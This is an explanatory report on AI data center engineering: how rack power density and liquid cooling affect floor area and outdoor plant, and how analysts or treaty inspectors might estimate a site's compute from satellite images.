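# Rack power density, liquid cooling and how visible AI clusters are from above

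## What a data center contains and which parts show from above

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that holds computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. In an AI data center, most of the electricity goes to accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI computing, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. The accelerators sit in servers, and the servers sit in cabinets called racks, which are about 0.6 m wide, a little over 1 m deep and a little over 2 m tall. Rack power density is the electrical power that one rack draws, in kilowatts (kW). Ordinary data centers draw about 10 kW per rack, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, which holds 72 GPUs, draws over 100 kW.

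So the same amount of computing now fits on far less floor. This matters to anyone who tries to judge a site's computing capacity from satellite images, such as a market analyst or an inspector under some future treaty. Most of the site doesn't shrink along with the racks, however, because of what happens to the electricity.

### From the grid to the chip

Grid power enters the site at high voltage through a substation, the yard or building where transformers step it down. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the later stages, in which the voltage falls from a medium-voltage supply to about 480 V inside the facility, then to 48 V within the rack, about 12 V on the server tray and about 1 V at the chip. The example chain in *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026) starts at 35 kV and ends at the same 1 V.

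The stages exist because delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current, and high currents need thick copper and waste energy heating it. Song and colleagues calculate that a future rack drawing 1 MW would need about 20,000 amperes at 48 V, but 1,250 amperes at 800 V, the voltage the industry is now moving toward.

The electrical equipment between the substation and the racks takes up a good deal of indoor space. Switchgear, which is banks of breakers and switches, splits the supply into circuits and isolates faults. When the grid fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) carries the load on batteries until the backup generators have started. Power distribution units then feed the racks. Each of these components gives off heat that depends on the load, according to the US government's *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* (Van Geet and Sickinger,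 2024).

Suppose 100 kWh enters the UPS. Van Geet and Sickinger put the efficiency of a modern UPS at 95% or better, so about 95 kWh comes out and 5 kWh warms the electrical room. The best grade of rack power supply they cite is 92% efficient, so it turns another 7.6 kWh into heat and passes 87.4 kWh to the boards. Converters there lose a little more before the current reaches the chips.

The usual accounting boundary runs between the UPS and the rack. IT power is what the servers, network and storage draw, including losses in the rack's own power supplies. Facility power is what the whole site draws, which adds cooling, lighting and conversion losses upstream of the racks. In the example, 95 of the 100 kWh count as IT energy.

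### From the chip to the outside air

A chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy. As a result, nearly all the electricity that IT equipment consumes turns into heat, according to *Can an AI Chatbot Help Heat Your House?* (Umland, Goetzler and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on reusing waste heat. The power figure that chip makers put on an accelerator's data sheet is usually its thermal design power, which *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) defines as the maximum heat that the cooling system is designed to remove from the chip under any workload.

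Fans and air conditioning can remove the heat from a 10 kW rack. At 100 kW per rack, air can't carry the heat away well enough, so operators use direct-to-chip cooling, in which pumps push liquid through metal plates (cold plates) that sit on the chips. The warmed liquid flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), an indoor pump and heat exchanger that transfers the heat to the building's liquid loop without mixing the two liquids. Van Geet and Sickinger describe several liquid-cooled designs as hybrids, in which air still removes the heat that the cold plates don't capture.

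The building's water then carries the heat to the heat rejection plant, the outdoor equipment that passes it to the air. Becker, Sickinger and colleagues, in *Data Center High-Temperature Liquid Cooling and Heat Reuse Techno-Economic Study*, rank the main options, starting with the one that usually needs the least energy and water:

- A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans. It evaporates no water, and it can never make the liquid colder than the outside air.
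- A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water, usually with a few large fans on top.
- A chiller is a refrigeration machine, so it can make water colder than the outside air. An air-cooled chiller has its own fans and usually stands outdoors. A water-cooled chiller usually stands indoors and sends its heat to a cooling tower.

The choice depends heavily on how warm the water supplied to the racks can be. Becker and colleagues assume that a dry cooler can bring water to within about 11 °C of the air temperature. On their design day for Alexandria, Virginia, the air is about 37 °C, so the water would be about 48 °C. Dry coolers alone are enough for hardware that tolerates 50 °C water, but hardware that needs 32 °C water would require additional cooling that day.

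Cooling also uses electricity, which becomes heat too. Becker and colleagues assume that a chiller moves 4.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity. To move the example's 100 kWh of heat outdoors, the chiller would draw another 22 kWh, and 122 kWh would end up in the air. Dry cooler fans, assumed to draw 4.5% of the heat load, would add only 4.5 kWh.

The standard measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), facility power divided by IT power. In the example, PUE is 122/95, or about 1.29, with the chiller and 104.5/95, or 1.10, with the dry cooler. These figures leave out pumps, lighting and transformer losses. Real sites have similar ratios. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical ratio of about 1.3, while Becker and colleagues report 1.034 over twelve months for their laboratory's liquid-cooled data center, which has no chillers.

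Two versions of PUE are in use, and confusing them causes errors. Ordinary PUE compares energy over a period, normally a year, so it averages over cool nights and idle hours. Peak PUE compares capacities and is the one to use for sizing equipment, because the plant has to cope with a full load on the hottest afternoon. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents how the group estimates capacity from images and permits, assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else unless there is evidence for another value. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *data centers* overview. The capacity a developer requests from the grid includes a design margin on top of facility power.

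Umland and colleagues list the ground, nearby water and heating networks as alternatives to releasing heat into the air above the site, but add that heat recovery remains rare in the United States. Even where heat is recovered, the share may be small. Efficiency figures from Becker and colleagues imply that their laboratory reuses about a tenth of its IT energy as heat. Van Geet and Sickinger write that most data centers with a heat customer keep a redundant cooling system for times when the customer can't take the heat.

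Nothing in this chain depends on how many racks share the load. Ten megawatts of computers give off ten megawatts of heat whether they fill 1,000 racks of 10 kW or 100 racks of 100 kW. With the denser racks, the floor area directly under them drops from a little over 600 m² to a little over 60 m².

### Which parts stand outdoors

Cooling equipment has to be open to the atmosphere because it gives off hot air or water vapor. Generators need an exhaust, and substations in many countries are outdoors. The racks and most of the equipment that supplies them are under a roof. The table draws on Epoch AI's methodology and the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 guide, *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

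| Part | Usual place | Appearance from above |
|---|---|---|
| Substation | Outdoors in the US; often inside a building in China, sometimes in the United Arab Emirates | Gray slab with transformers, metal frames and lines, or a plain block with cables coming out |
| Backup generators | Outdoors, beside the data hall | Rows of narrow boxes without fans, sometimes with exhaust stacks |
| Switchgear, UPS, batteries | Indoors | Not visible |
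| Racks, accelerators, CDUs | Indoors | Not visible |
| Water-cooled chillers | Usually indoors | Usually only their cooling towers show |
| Air-cooled chillers, dry coolers | Outdoors, on the ground or the roof | Rows of boxes with many small fans |
| Cooling towers | Outdoors | Blocks with a few large round fans |

Epoch AI distinguishes modern AI data centers from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling equipment, generators and a substation. The equipment an analyst can identify depends on image resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. The Federation of American Scientists considers 50 cm enough to identify most features, though seeing the small fans on chillers requires finer images.

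Amazon's standard data center is an exception. It has no obvious fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium accelerators, according to Epoch AI, which expects the design to become less viable as densities rise. The guide from the Federation of American Scientists cites a 2024 assessment by Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who doubted that images can reveal the type of chips, their number or their power consumption. According to the guide, nobody can see GPUs from orbit, but the visible equipment still supports a broad estimate of capacity, and images taken during construction, before the roof goes on, can show how many rows of racks the builder has planned.

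### Hall, building and campus

The quoted "size" of a data center can refer to at least three things. The data hall is the indoor space that holds the racks. The building contains one or more data halls plus electrical rooms, pumps, offices and perhaps chillers. The campus is the whole plot, including all its buildings, cooling yards, generators, substation, roads and parking, and often land the owner is keeping for later.

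A satellite image shows the outlines of the building and the campus. The data hall, the part that rack density affects most directly, is hidden under the roof.

Power per square meter differs greatly between a rack, a data center and a campus. A 100 kW rack draws more than 150 kW for each square meter it stands on. Umland and colleagues describe a typical very large data center with 250 MW of IT power on 500,000 square feet (46,500 m²), or about 5.4 kW per square meter. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres, and its planned 1.2 GW comes to about a third of a kilowatt per square meter. A figure for power per area is therefore useful only if the reader knows which area it refers to. An analyst who applied the rack figure to a campus would overestimate its power by a factor of more than 400.

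### Two factors that set the area

For any of these areas, and for the outdoor plant as well, one identity separates the effect of better chips from the effect of denser racks:

(area per unit of compute) = (watts per unit of compute) × (area per watt)

The watts cancel, so the identity is true by definition. It is useful because different things drive the two factors.

Better chips lower the first factor. The unit of compute here is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the peak 8-bit speed of one Nvidia H100, which is 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. This excludes the doubling that data sheets claim for sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros in the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page estimates that this Nebraska site holds 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power, or about 1,190 W per H100e. It projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028, or about 440 W each. For a given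 amount of compute, such a gain shrinks everything that scales with power, both inside and outside the building.

Denser racks lower the second factor, area per watt, but mainly for the data hall. In the hall, it equals the floor area one rack needs, including its share of the aisles, divided by the rack's power. If the floor area per rack stays the same, going from 10 kW to 100 kW per rack cuts the area per watt to a tenth. For cooling towers or a substation, area per watt depends on how much heat or power a square meter of that equipment can handle, not on rack density. If a new generation of hardware needs half the watts per unit of compute and packs ten times the power into each rack, the data hall for the same compute shrinks to a twentieth of its old size, but the outdoor plant shrinks only to half.

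Rack density also has some indirect effects outdoors. Liquid cooling can allow warmer water, which makes a different type of cooling plant possible. Very dense racks are also changing the electrical equipment. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) links the approach of 1 MW racks to a shift from 480 V alternating current to distribution at around 800 V direct current. It also describes growing interest in solid-state transformers, which replace a conventional transformer with power electronics and far smaller magnetic parts, and predicts a dramatic cut in the footprint of the power equipment. Song and colleagues are more cautious, because the insulation each module needs limits what the approach can achieve.

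### Why compare sites at fixed compute

Comparing actual sites from different years is a poor way to judge the effect of rack density, because leading sites keep growing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that the record for IT power at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A leading site of 2026 would therefore have more buildings and more cooling equipment than one of 2024, and an observer might mistakenly attribute the difference to denser racks.

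It makes sense to hold compute constant, because compute is what an analyst usually wants to know and what a treaty would probably limit. If power were held constant instead, the outdoor plant would be about the same size for every generation of hardware, which would hide the gain from better chips.

A convenient amount is 100,000 H100e, about 2 × 10^20 operations per second at peak. Epoch AI gives this as the capacity of the leading data centers in mid-2024 and estimates about the same for the cluster that trained xAI's Grok 4. The H100e counts only peak arithmetic, so two clusters with equal ratings can differ in memory, networking and the speed they reach in practice. Those differences hardly matter for sizing a site. The hardware generation matters more, because 100,000 H100e can come from any of three generations of Nvidia hardware, which need different numbers of racks and megawatts.

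## From a quantity of compute to racks and megawatts

To convert 100,000 H100e into racks and megawatts, an analyst needs to know how fast one GPU is, how many GPUs fit in a rack and how much power the rack draws. Nvidia publishes the first two. Rack power is harder to determine because Nvidia gives no official figure for its newest hardware.

### Rack power up to 2026

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and advises their operators, asks respondents to its yearly survey for the most common rack density at their site. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of just over 11 kW, up from 9 kW a year earlier. A few new sites with typical racks above 30 kW account for much of the increase. Without them the average is 7.8 kW, and the most common answer is still 4–5 kW. About one operator in seven has at least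 one rack of 50 kW or more.

AFCOM, an association of data center managers, finds a much steeper rise in its survey, from 7 kW per rack in 2021 to 16 kW in 2025 and 27 kW in 2026, according to Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?* Uptime's average gives a company's server room the same weight as a gigawatt campus, which may explain some of the gap. Neither survey helps much in estimating the density of an AI cluster, which depends largely on the choice of hardware.

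Nvidia's own eight-GPU H100 server, the DGX H100, draws up to 10.2 kW, about as much as a whole ordinary rack. Operators commonly install four per rack, for a total of 32 GPUs and up to about 41 kW. In a hall that can cool only 25 kW per rack, they would install two per rack and need twice as many racks for the same power.

With the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia started selling the whole rack as one machine. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts this rack and its successor, the GB300 NVL72, at 120–140 kW. TweakTown's *AI servers of the future* gives 132 kW for the GB200. Many data centers couldn't handle more than 100 kW per rack when the GB200 came out, so Nvidia also offered the NVL36x2, which spreads 72 GPUs over two racks.

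The current generation is the Vera Rubin NVL72, which also has 72 GPUs. Nvidia was due to start shipping it to eight cloud companies in autumn 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*, and Nvidia's product page now lists it as available. Neither that page nor Nvidia's June 2026 data sheet gives the rack's power.

The most widely repeated figures are 190 kW and 230 kW, for two power settings called Max-Q and Max-P. The cloud company Spheron traces both to a single analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo, so repetition doesn't make them better supported. Chu and colleagues give 180–220 kW. The nearest thing to a primary source is *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* from Supermicro, which builds and sells these systems. It sizes the cooling for 227 kW per rack, which may include some margin but supports the upper end of the range.

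A rough sum of the components' power is also consistent with a 220 kW rack. Chu and colleagues put each Rubin board, which carries two GPUs and one CPU, at about 4,800 W. The rack's 36 boards therefore draw about 173 kW, which leaves 47 kW for switch chips, network cards, storage and conversion losses. The equivalent GB200 board draws about 3,000 W, or 108 kW for 36 boards.

Part of the spread between 190 and 230 kW comes from a power setting that the owner chooses in software. Max-Q limits each GPU to 1,800 W and Max-P to 2,300 W, and owners can set other limits below 2,300 W. According to Chu and colleagues, Max-P raises the rack's power by 20% but its performance by much less, while Nvidia says the GPUs reach the same peak speed in both settings. Two clusters with the same H100e rating could therefore differ by a fifth in power draw.

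### Why the GPUs sit so close together

A large AI model doesn't fit in the memory of one GPU (288 GB for Rubin), so operators split it across many GPUs. These have to exchange intermediate results many times for each piece of text they process, and a GPU does no useful work while it waits for data.

Within a rack, Nvidia connects the GPUs with NVLink, its own network design, which links every GPU directly to every switch chip. A Rubin GPU can send 14.4 terabits per second over NVLink and receive as much at the same time. Its connection to the network between racks carries 1.6 terabits per second each way, a ninth as much.

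NVLink runs over copper, which at these speeds works only over short distances because losses in a cable or circuit board grow with the signal's frequency. Chu and colleagues describe links of about a meter, in a bundle of some 5,000 cables at the back of the rack.

Optical fiber reaches much further than copper, but it needs a transceiver at each end to convert between electrical signals and light. A transceiver that carries 800 gigabits per second draws 16–17 W, according to Chu and colleagues. Running NVLink over fiber would take 18 of these at each GPU and another 18 per GPU at the switches. Together they would draw about 600 W per GPU, or 43 kW per rack, roughly a fifth of what a Rubin rack draws. Conversion and each extra switch in a larger network also add delay, while a meter of copper adds only about 5 nanoseconds.

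Because copper links reach only a meter or so, designers who want more GPUs in the fast network have to pack them more densely. AMD's Helios system uses a wider rack instead. Chu and colleagues think this could make the signals harder to preserve, since they have to travel further across the circuit boards.

### The 600 kW rack and its delay

Nvidia tried to take this much further with a rack called Kyber. At the company's 2025 GTC conference, chief executive Jensen Huang said it would draw 600 kW and launch in the second half of 2027, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. Huang said Nvidia was announcing it early because customers have to plan land and power two to three years ahead. Nvidia later described Kyber as connecting 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs, with an 800-volt supply. Nvidia was counting each piece of silicon as a GPU, with four to a package, so the rack would have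 held 144 packages.

In March 2026 Nvidia showed a different version of Kyber, with 36 compute trays instead of 72, and named it NVL144 after its number of packages. Nvidia didn't restate the power. The name NVL576 now refers to a multi-rack system unveiled at the same event (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026, *Nvidia*), which links eight racks of the current format. Someone who reads "NVL576" in a permit or a press report therefore needs to check the date before assuming it means one 600 kW rack.

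On July 6, 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped by more than a year, to 2028. The cause was the midplane, a large circuit board with compute trays plugged into one side and switch trays into the other. Connecting 144 GPUs without it would take more than 20,000 cables, according to 龙, in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The midplane has 78 layers and is very hard to manufacture. The Next Web reported that Nvidia had a fallback, which was to join two current racks together, but dropped it after cloud companies objected to the odd design and the work of running it. That leaves Nvidia without a proven way to scale Rubin Ultra beyond its current rack format, according to James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*.

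SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had cancelled the Rubin Ultra version with four pieces of silicon per package and kept a version with two. A Kyber rack with 144 of the smaller packages would hold half the silicon of the 2025 design. If power falls in proportion, the rack would draw around 300 kW, but that is a guess.

In the meantime, SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to sell many more racks in the current format, 龙 reports. If the delay holds, racks of roughly 200 kW will probably remain the densest that Nvidia ships in quantity until 2028, and an analyst who assumed 600 kW racks for a site opening in 2027 would expect only about a third of the actual number of racks. Earlier forecasts were also too high. TweakTown reported that Blackwell Ultra (the GB300 generation) and Rubin racks were expected to draw 250–900 kW, but they draw up to about 140 and 230 kW respectively.

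### Why air can't keep up

The airflow a rack needs follows from a simple heat balance:

airflow = rack power / (heat capacity of air × temperature rise)

A cubic meter of air takes up about 1.2 kJ for each degree it warms. If the air warms by 15 °C on its way through the rack, removing 132 kW takes 132 / (1.2 × 15), or about 7.3 m³ of air per second. Liquid coolant is usually 75% water and 25% propylene glycol, according to *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, a post on Nvidia's blog (Parker, 2026). A liter of this mixture takes up about 3.9 kJ per degree, so a 132 kW rack needs about 3.4 liters per second if the coolant warms by 10 °C.

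| Rack | Power | Air needed (15 °C rise) | Average air speed across the rack's front | Coolant needed (10 °C rise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 kW | 0.6 m³/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.3 l/s |
| H100, four servers | 41 kW | 2.3 m³/s | 1.9 m/s | 1.1 l/s |
| GB200 NVL72 | 132 kW | 7.3 m³/s | 6.1 m/s | 3.4 l/s |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, Max-P | 230 kW | 12.8 m³/s | 10.6 m/s | 5.9 l/s |

The air speeds assume that the whole front of the rack, about 1.2 m², is open. In reality the air has to pass between the components, so it moves much faster. Fan power is the bigger obstacle. For a given set of passages, it rises with roughly the cube of the flow, so pushing 13 times as much air through the same rack would take more than 2,000 times the fan power. Designers can widen the passages, but that leaves less room for GPUs.

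Letting the air warm by 30 °C instead would halve the flow, to 3.7 m³ per second for the GB200 rack. That is still over six times what an ordinary rack needs, and the components near the outlet would sit in much hotter air. The coolant has about 1/2,000 of the volume of the air it replaces and fits through ordinary pipes.

### The cold-plate loop

The loop starts at the coolant distribution unit, which pumps coolant through pipes to the rack. There, a vertical manifold divides the flow among the trays. Each tray connects through fittings that seal themselves when a technician pulls the tray out. Inside a Rubin tray, a second manifold feeds the cold plates.

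A thin layer of liquid metal carries heat from the GPU's lid to the cold plate, where channels only about 0.1 mm apart give the coolant a large surface from which to pick it up. The warmed coolant then returns to the CDU. Parker gives temperatures of up to 45 °C on the way in and roughly 55 °C on the way out, the same 10 °C rise as in the table. Coolant this warm mainly affects the choice of outdoor cooling equipment.

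Chu and colleagues describe the compute trays of the GB200 and GB300 as 85% liquid-cooled and 15% air-cooled. If the same split holds for the whole 132 kW rack, air must remove about 20 kW, twice the heat of an entire ordinary rack, so a hall of GB200s needs a substantial air system as well as a liquid loop.

Rubin racks have no fans. Cold plates cover the network cards, storage drives and power converters as well as the GPUs. Even the busbar, the copper bar that distributes power inside the rack, is liquid-cooled. At about 50 volts, a 220 kW rack draws 4,400 amperes, and Chu and colleagues put the bar's rating at over 5,000 amperes.

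One CDU today serves around 10 GB200 racks, or 1.3 MW, and the largest CDUs that stand in a row with the racks can handle about 2 MW. Ten Rubin racks at the Max-P setting would exceed that capacity. Chu and colleagues think most large operators want to keep ten racks per CDU, and they expect future CDUs of 3–6 MW.

### Converting the running example

When it knows the number of chips at a site, Epoch AI estimates the power with this formula:

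IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

The IT overhead accounts for equipment outside the AI servers, such as network switches and storage. Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for every type of chip, based on expert advice and the reference design for the GB200 NVL72.

Nvidia lists the GB200's 8-bit speed as 10 × 10^15 operations per second per GPU with sparsity, which halves to 5 × 10^15 without it. Dividing by the H100's 1.979 × 10^15 gives 2.53 H100e per GPU. A cluster of 100,000 H100e therefore needs about 39,600 GPUs, which fill 550 racks. Each GPU's share of a 132 kW rack is 1.83 kW, and the overhead raises this to 2.09 kW, so the 39,600 GPUs need 83 MW of IT power.

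| Hardware | GPUs per rack | Rack power | H100e per GPU | GPUs needed | GPU racks | IT power | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, four servers per rack | 32 | 41 kW | 1 | 100,000 | 3,125 | 145 MW | 1,450 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 132 kW | 2.53 | 39,600 | 550 | 83 MW | 830 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | up to 140 kW | 2.53 | 39,600 | 550 | up to 88 MW | up to 880 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 190–230 kW | 8.84 | 11,300 | 157 | 34–41 MW | 340–410 |

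For a given amount of compute, the number of GPU racks falls about twentyfold from the H100 to Rubin, but the power falls only about fourfold. The remaining factor of about five comes from putting more power into each rack, which doesn't reduce the cooling or substation capacity needed. The GB300 brings no improvement on this measure because Nvidia raised its 4-bit speed but not its 8-bit speed.

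The rack counts leave out network and storage equipment, much of which stands in separate racks. In the GB200 cluster, the 14% overhead is about 10 MW. At an illustrative 20 kW per rack, that would mean about 500 network and storage racks, nearly as many as the GPU racks. In the Rubin cluster, they would outnumber the GPU racks. The total number of racks therefore falls by less than the twentyfold drop in GPU racks.

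The estimate of a cluster's megawatts can depend on how server power is calculated. When Epoch AI lacks a server's specifications, it multiplies the power of the chip alone by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and the IT overhead. It derived this factor from the GB200. For a GB200 GPU of 1,200 W, this gives 2.09 kW, the same as above. For the H100, a 700 W chip, it gives 122 MW for the cluster instead of 145 MW. The higher figure seems better for sizing because it starts from the maximum power of a real H100 server.

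Two outside figures for Rubin fall on either side of the range. Nvidia's product page describes a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kW per GPU. At that rate, the running example would need only 28 MW. But 40,000 GPUs fill 556 racks, which would draw 106 MW on their own at 190 kW each, so Nvidia must be assuming a lower average draw per rack. The page specifies Nvidia's own site design and a feature called MaxLPS, and Chu and colleagues report that several large operators already run their GPUs below maximum power to get more computing from each watt.

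Supermicro, however, offers a 5 MW unit of 1,152 GPUs, which would put the running example at 49 MW. The 5 MW looks like facility power, because sixteen racks at 227 kW each draw 3.6 MW, the IT overhead raises that to 4.1 MW, and a peak PUE of 1.2 raises it to 5.0 MW. With the same PUE, the example's 34–41 MW of IT power becomes 41–49 MW for the whole facility, so the 49 MW based on Supermicro's unit agrees with the upper end.

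Analysts of satellite images usually have to work backward from power to compute, and the result depends heavily on the hardware generation. A site with 83 MW of IT power would hold about 57,000 H100e if it contains H100s, 100,000 with GB200s, and 200,000–240,000 with Rubin racks. To judge which generation a site contains, Epoch AI uses estimates of which companies own which chips and assumes that chips go into service about one quarter after they are sold.

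### How much depends on 8-bit arithmetic

Chips can do arithmetic on numbers of different lengths. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip can process more of them per second. Epoch AI chose 8-bit floating-point numbers for the H100e because, to its knowledge, most frontier training runs use them.

This choice favors Rubin. Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia doubled the width of the arithmetic units for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but not for 16-bit ones. As a result, a Rubin GPU is 3.5 times as fast as a GB200 GPU in 8-bit arithmetic but only 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit.

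If the cluster had to match 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic instead, the GB200 cluster would still need 550 racks and 83 MW, because the H100 and the GB200 both run at half their 8-bit speed. The Rubin cluster would grow from 157 racks to 344, and its power from 34–41 MW to 74–90 MW. It would need fewer racks than the GB200 cluster but save little or no power. In 4-bit arithmetic, 79 Rubin racks drawing 17–21 MW would match 100,000 H100s, because the H100 has no 4-bit mode and would still run at its 8-bit speed.

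A treaty that set a limit in H100e would therefore need to specify the number format and say that 8-bit means floating point. The H100 handles 8-bit integers as fast as 8-bit floating-point numbers, but Nvidia's data sheet lists the Rubin GPU at only 0.25 × 10^15 8-bit integer operations per second, about an eighth of the H100's speed. Someone who used the integer figure would conclude that the running example needs 11,000 Rubin racks.

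Two other features of Nvidia's specifications can each cause a twofold error. The GB200's headline speeds include sparsity, but Rubin's 8-bit figure excludes it. Also, one "GB200" is strictly a module with two GPUs, but Epoch AI finds that when people in the industry mention 50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips, they usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

### Tokens per megawatt

Nvidia prefers a different measure, the output an operator gets from each watt. Its *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* argues that this matters most because power now limits the growth of AI. The measure makes sense for a company that sells AI services from a site with a fixed grid connection. Nvidia counts output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and advertises up to 10 times as many tokens per megawatt for Vera Rubin as for the GB200.

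The gain in peak 8-bit speed per megawatt, however, is only 2.0 to 2.4 times. The two numbers are consistent because they measure different things.

To generate a token, a GPU has to read a large part of the model from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Chu and colleagues put Rubin's gain in memory bandwidth at about 2.8 times. NVLink is also twice as fast as before, and a model that can run in 4-bit arithmetic runs faster still. The H100e rating doesn't include any of these gains.

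The claim also applies to one workload, the model Kimi K2-Thinking with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. Nvidia's data sheet plots tokens per megawatt against the speed at which each user receives text. An operator who wants faster replies has to serve fewer users at once, so total output falls. The ratio between the two racks can change a lot along such a curve, and "up to" presumably refers to a point where the GB200 does badly. In a separate comparison of eight-GPU servers, Nvidia counted sparsity for the Rubin server but not for the older one, according to a footnote.

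Nvidia's claim about training is closer to the H100e figures. The company projects that Rubin can train a very large model in a month with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200. Each Rubin GPU draws 1.4 to 1.7 times as much power, so Rubin would cut total power by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8.

The Rubin cluster's 157 GPU racks alone draw at least 30 MW at the reported settings. An analyst who took the tenfold claim as a gain in computing speed would expect the whole cluster to need only about 8 MW, a tenth of the GB200 cluster's 83 MW.

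## Sizing the data hall and the building

A rack 0.6 m wide and 1.2 m deep covers 0.7 m², but technicians need an aisle in front of it and another behind. Each row shares these aisles with the rows on either side, so if both aisles are 1.8 m wide, a rack takes up 0.6 × (1.2 + 1.8), or 1.8 m². Some AI racks are larger, such as one of Supermicro's liquid-cooled Blackwell racks, which measures 0.8 by 1.47 m and takes up 2.6 m² with the same aisles. Walkways at the ends of the rows bring this to about 3 m² per rack, a reasonable allowance for all three hardware generations in the running example.

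A full estimate has three steps:

1. Multiply the number of GPU racks by 3 m².
2. Add the network and storage racks, and the equipment that shares the hall with them, such as CDUs and air handlers.
3. Add the rest of the building, such as electrical rooms and corridors.

### From racks to a data hall

Published designs give the sizes needed for the second step. *EcoStruxure Reference Design 109*, from the power and cooling equipment maker Schneider Electric, describes a hall of GB200 racks for three clusters of 1,152 GPUs each. The hall contains 48 GPU racks of 132 kW and 48 network racks of 22 kW, for a total of 7.4 MW. Schneider Electric last revised the design in September 2025.

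The hall covers 510 m², or 5.3 m² for each of the 96 racks. At 3 m² per rack, including aisles, the racks would fill only 290 m². Most of the other 220 m² presumably goes to the CDUs and the fan walls, which are banks of large fans that blow cooled air into the room.

In Schneider's design, air has to remove 13% of the heat from the GPU racks and all of the heat from the network racks, which together make up a quarter of the hall's heat. The share is 28% in *AI Reference Design #020* (2024), for the GB200, and 22% in *AI Reference Design #028*, for the GB300, both from Vertiv, another equipment maker.

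Denser racks also tend to need more floor space each. In Schneider Electric's older *EcoStruxure Reference Design 100*, the hot aisle is 4 feet wide between 12 kW racks but 6 to 8 feet wide between AI racks, to leave room for airflow. A room with mostly 12 kW racks needs 3.8 m² per rack, and one with 73 kW liquid-cooled racks and their network racks needs 5.0 m². The GB200 hall averages 4.2 times as much power per rack as the first of these rooms, but only 3 times as much per square meter.

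At the 20 kW per rack used earlier, the GB200 version of the running example has about 510 network and storage racks. This fits the published designs from Schneider and Vertiv, which both have one network or storage rack for every GPU rack. Vertiv's GB200 design also has 12 racks that hold only cabling. For air-cooled racks like those of the H100, Schneider's design has one network rack for every four GPU racks. That ratio would give about 780 network racks for the running example, close to the 890 in the table below.

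| Hardware | GPU racks | Network and storage racks | GPU racks with aisles (3 m² each) | Whole data hall (5 m² per rack of any kind) | IT power per m² of hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3,125 | about 890 | 9,400 m² | 20,000 m² | 7 kW |
| GB200 NVL72 | 550 | about 510 | 1,650 m² | 5,300 m² | 16 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 157 | 210–250 | 470 m² | 1,800–2,100 m² | 19–20 kW |

The number of GPU racks falls twentyfold from the H100 to Rubin, but the hall shrinks only about tenfold because network and storage racks don't get denser as quickly. The Rubin row is the least certain. ITdaily's *Schneider Electric showcases reference blueprints for Vera Rubin AI racks* describes a layout in which groups of GPU racks share a central set of network, storage, CPU and support racks. If this layout needs fewer support racks, the hall could be smaller than in the table.

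### Power per square meter in real buildings

Real buildings have far less power per square meter than these halls. Published figures for real buildings mix several kinds of power, so the last column of the next table converts them all to IT power.

| Building | Floor area | Published or estimated power | kW per m², as given | kW of IT power per m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, one of eight buildings | 45,100 m² | 147 MW, facility power | 3.3 | 2.3 |
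| Colossus 1, Memphis | 72,900 m² | 300 MW, grid supply | 4.1 | about 2.9 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, two-story GPU building | 50,700 m² | 194.4 MW, data hall capacity | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, second building | 27,300 m² | 43.2 MW, data hall capacity | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Ajman, as announced | 100,000 m² | 100 MW, data hall capacity | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Epoch AI takes Abilene's area of 484,960 square feet per building from a blueprint. It chose 147 MW as the facility power per building after comparing six estimates between 139 and 190 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the campus's IT power at 824 MW, or 103 MW per building, which implies a peak PUE of about 1.4. The GB200 version of the running example, at 83 MW, would fill about four-fifths of one building.

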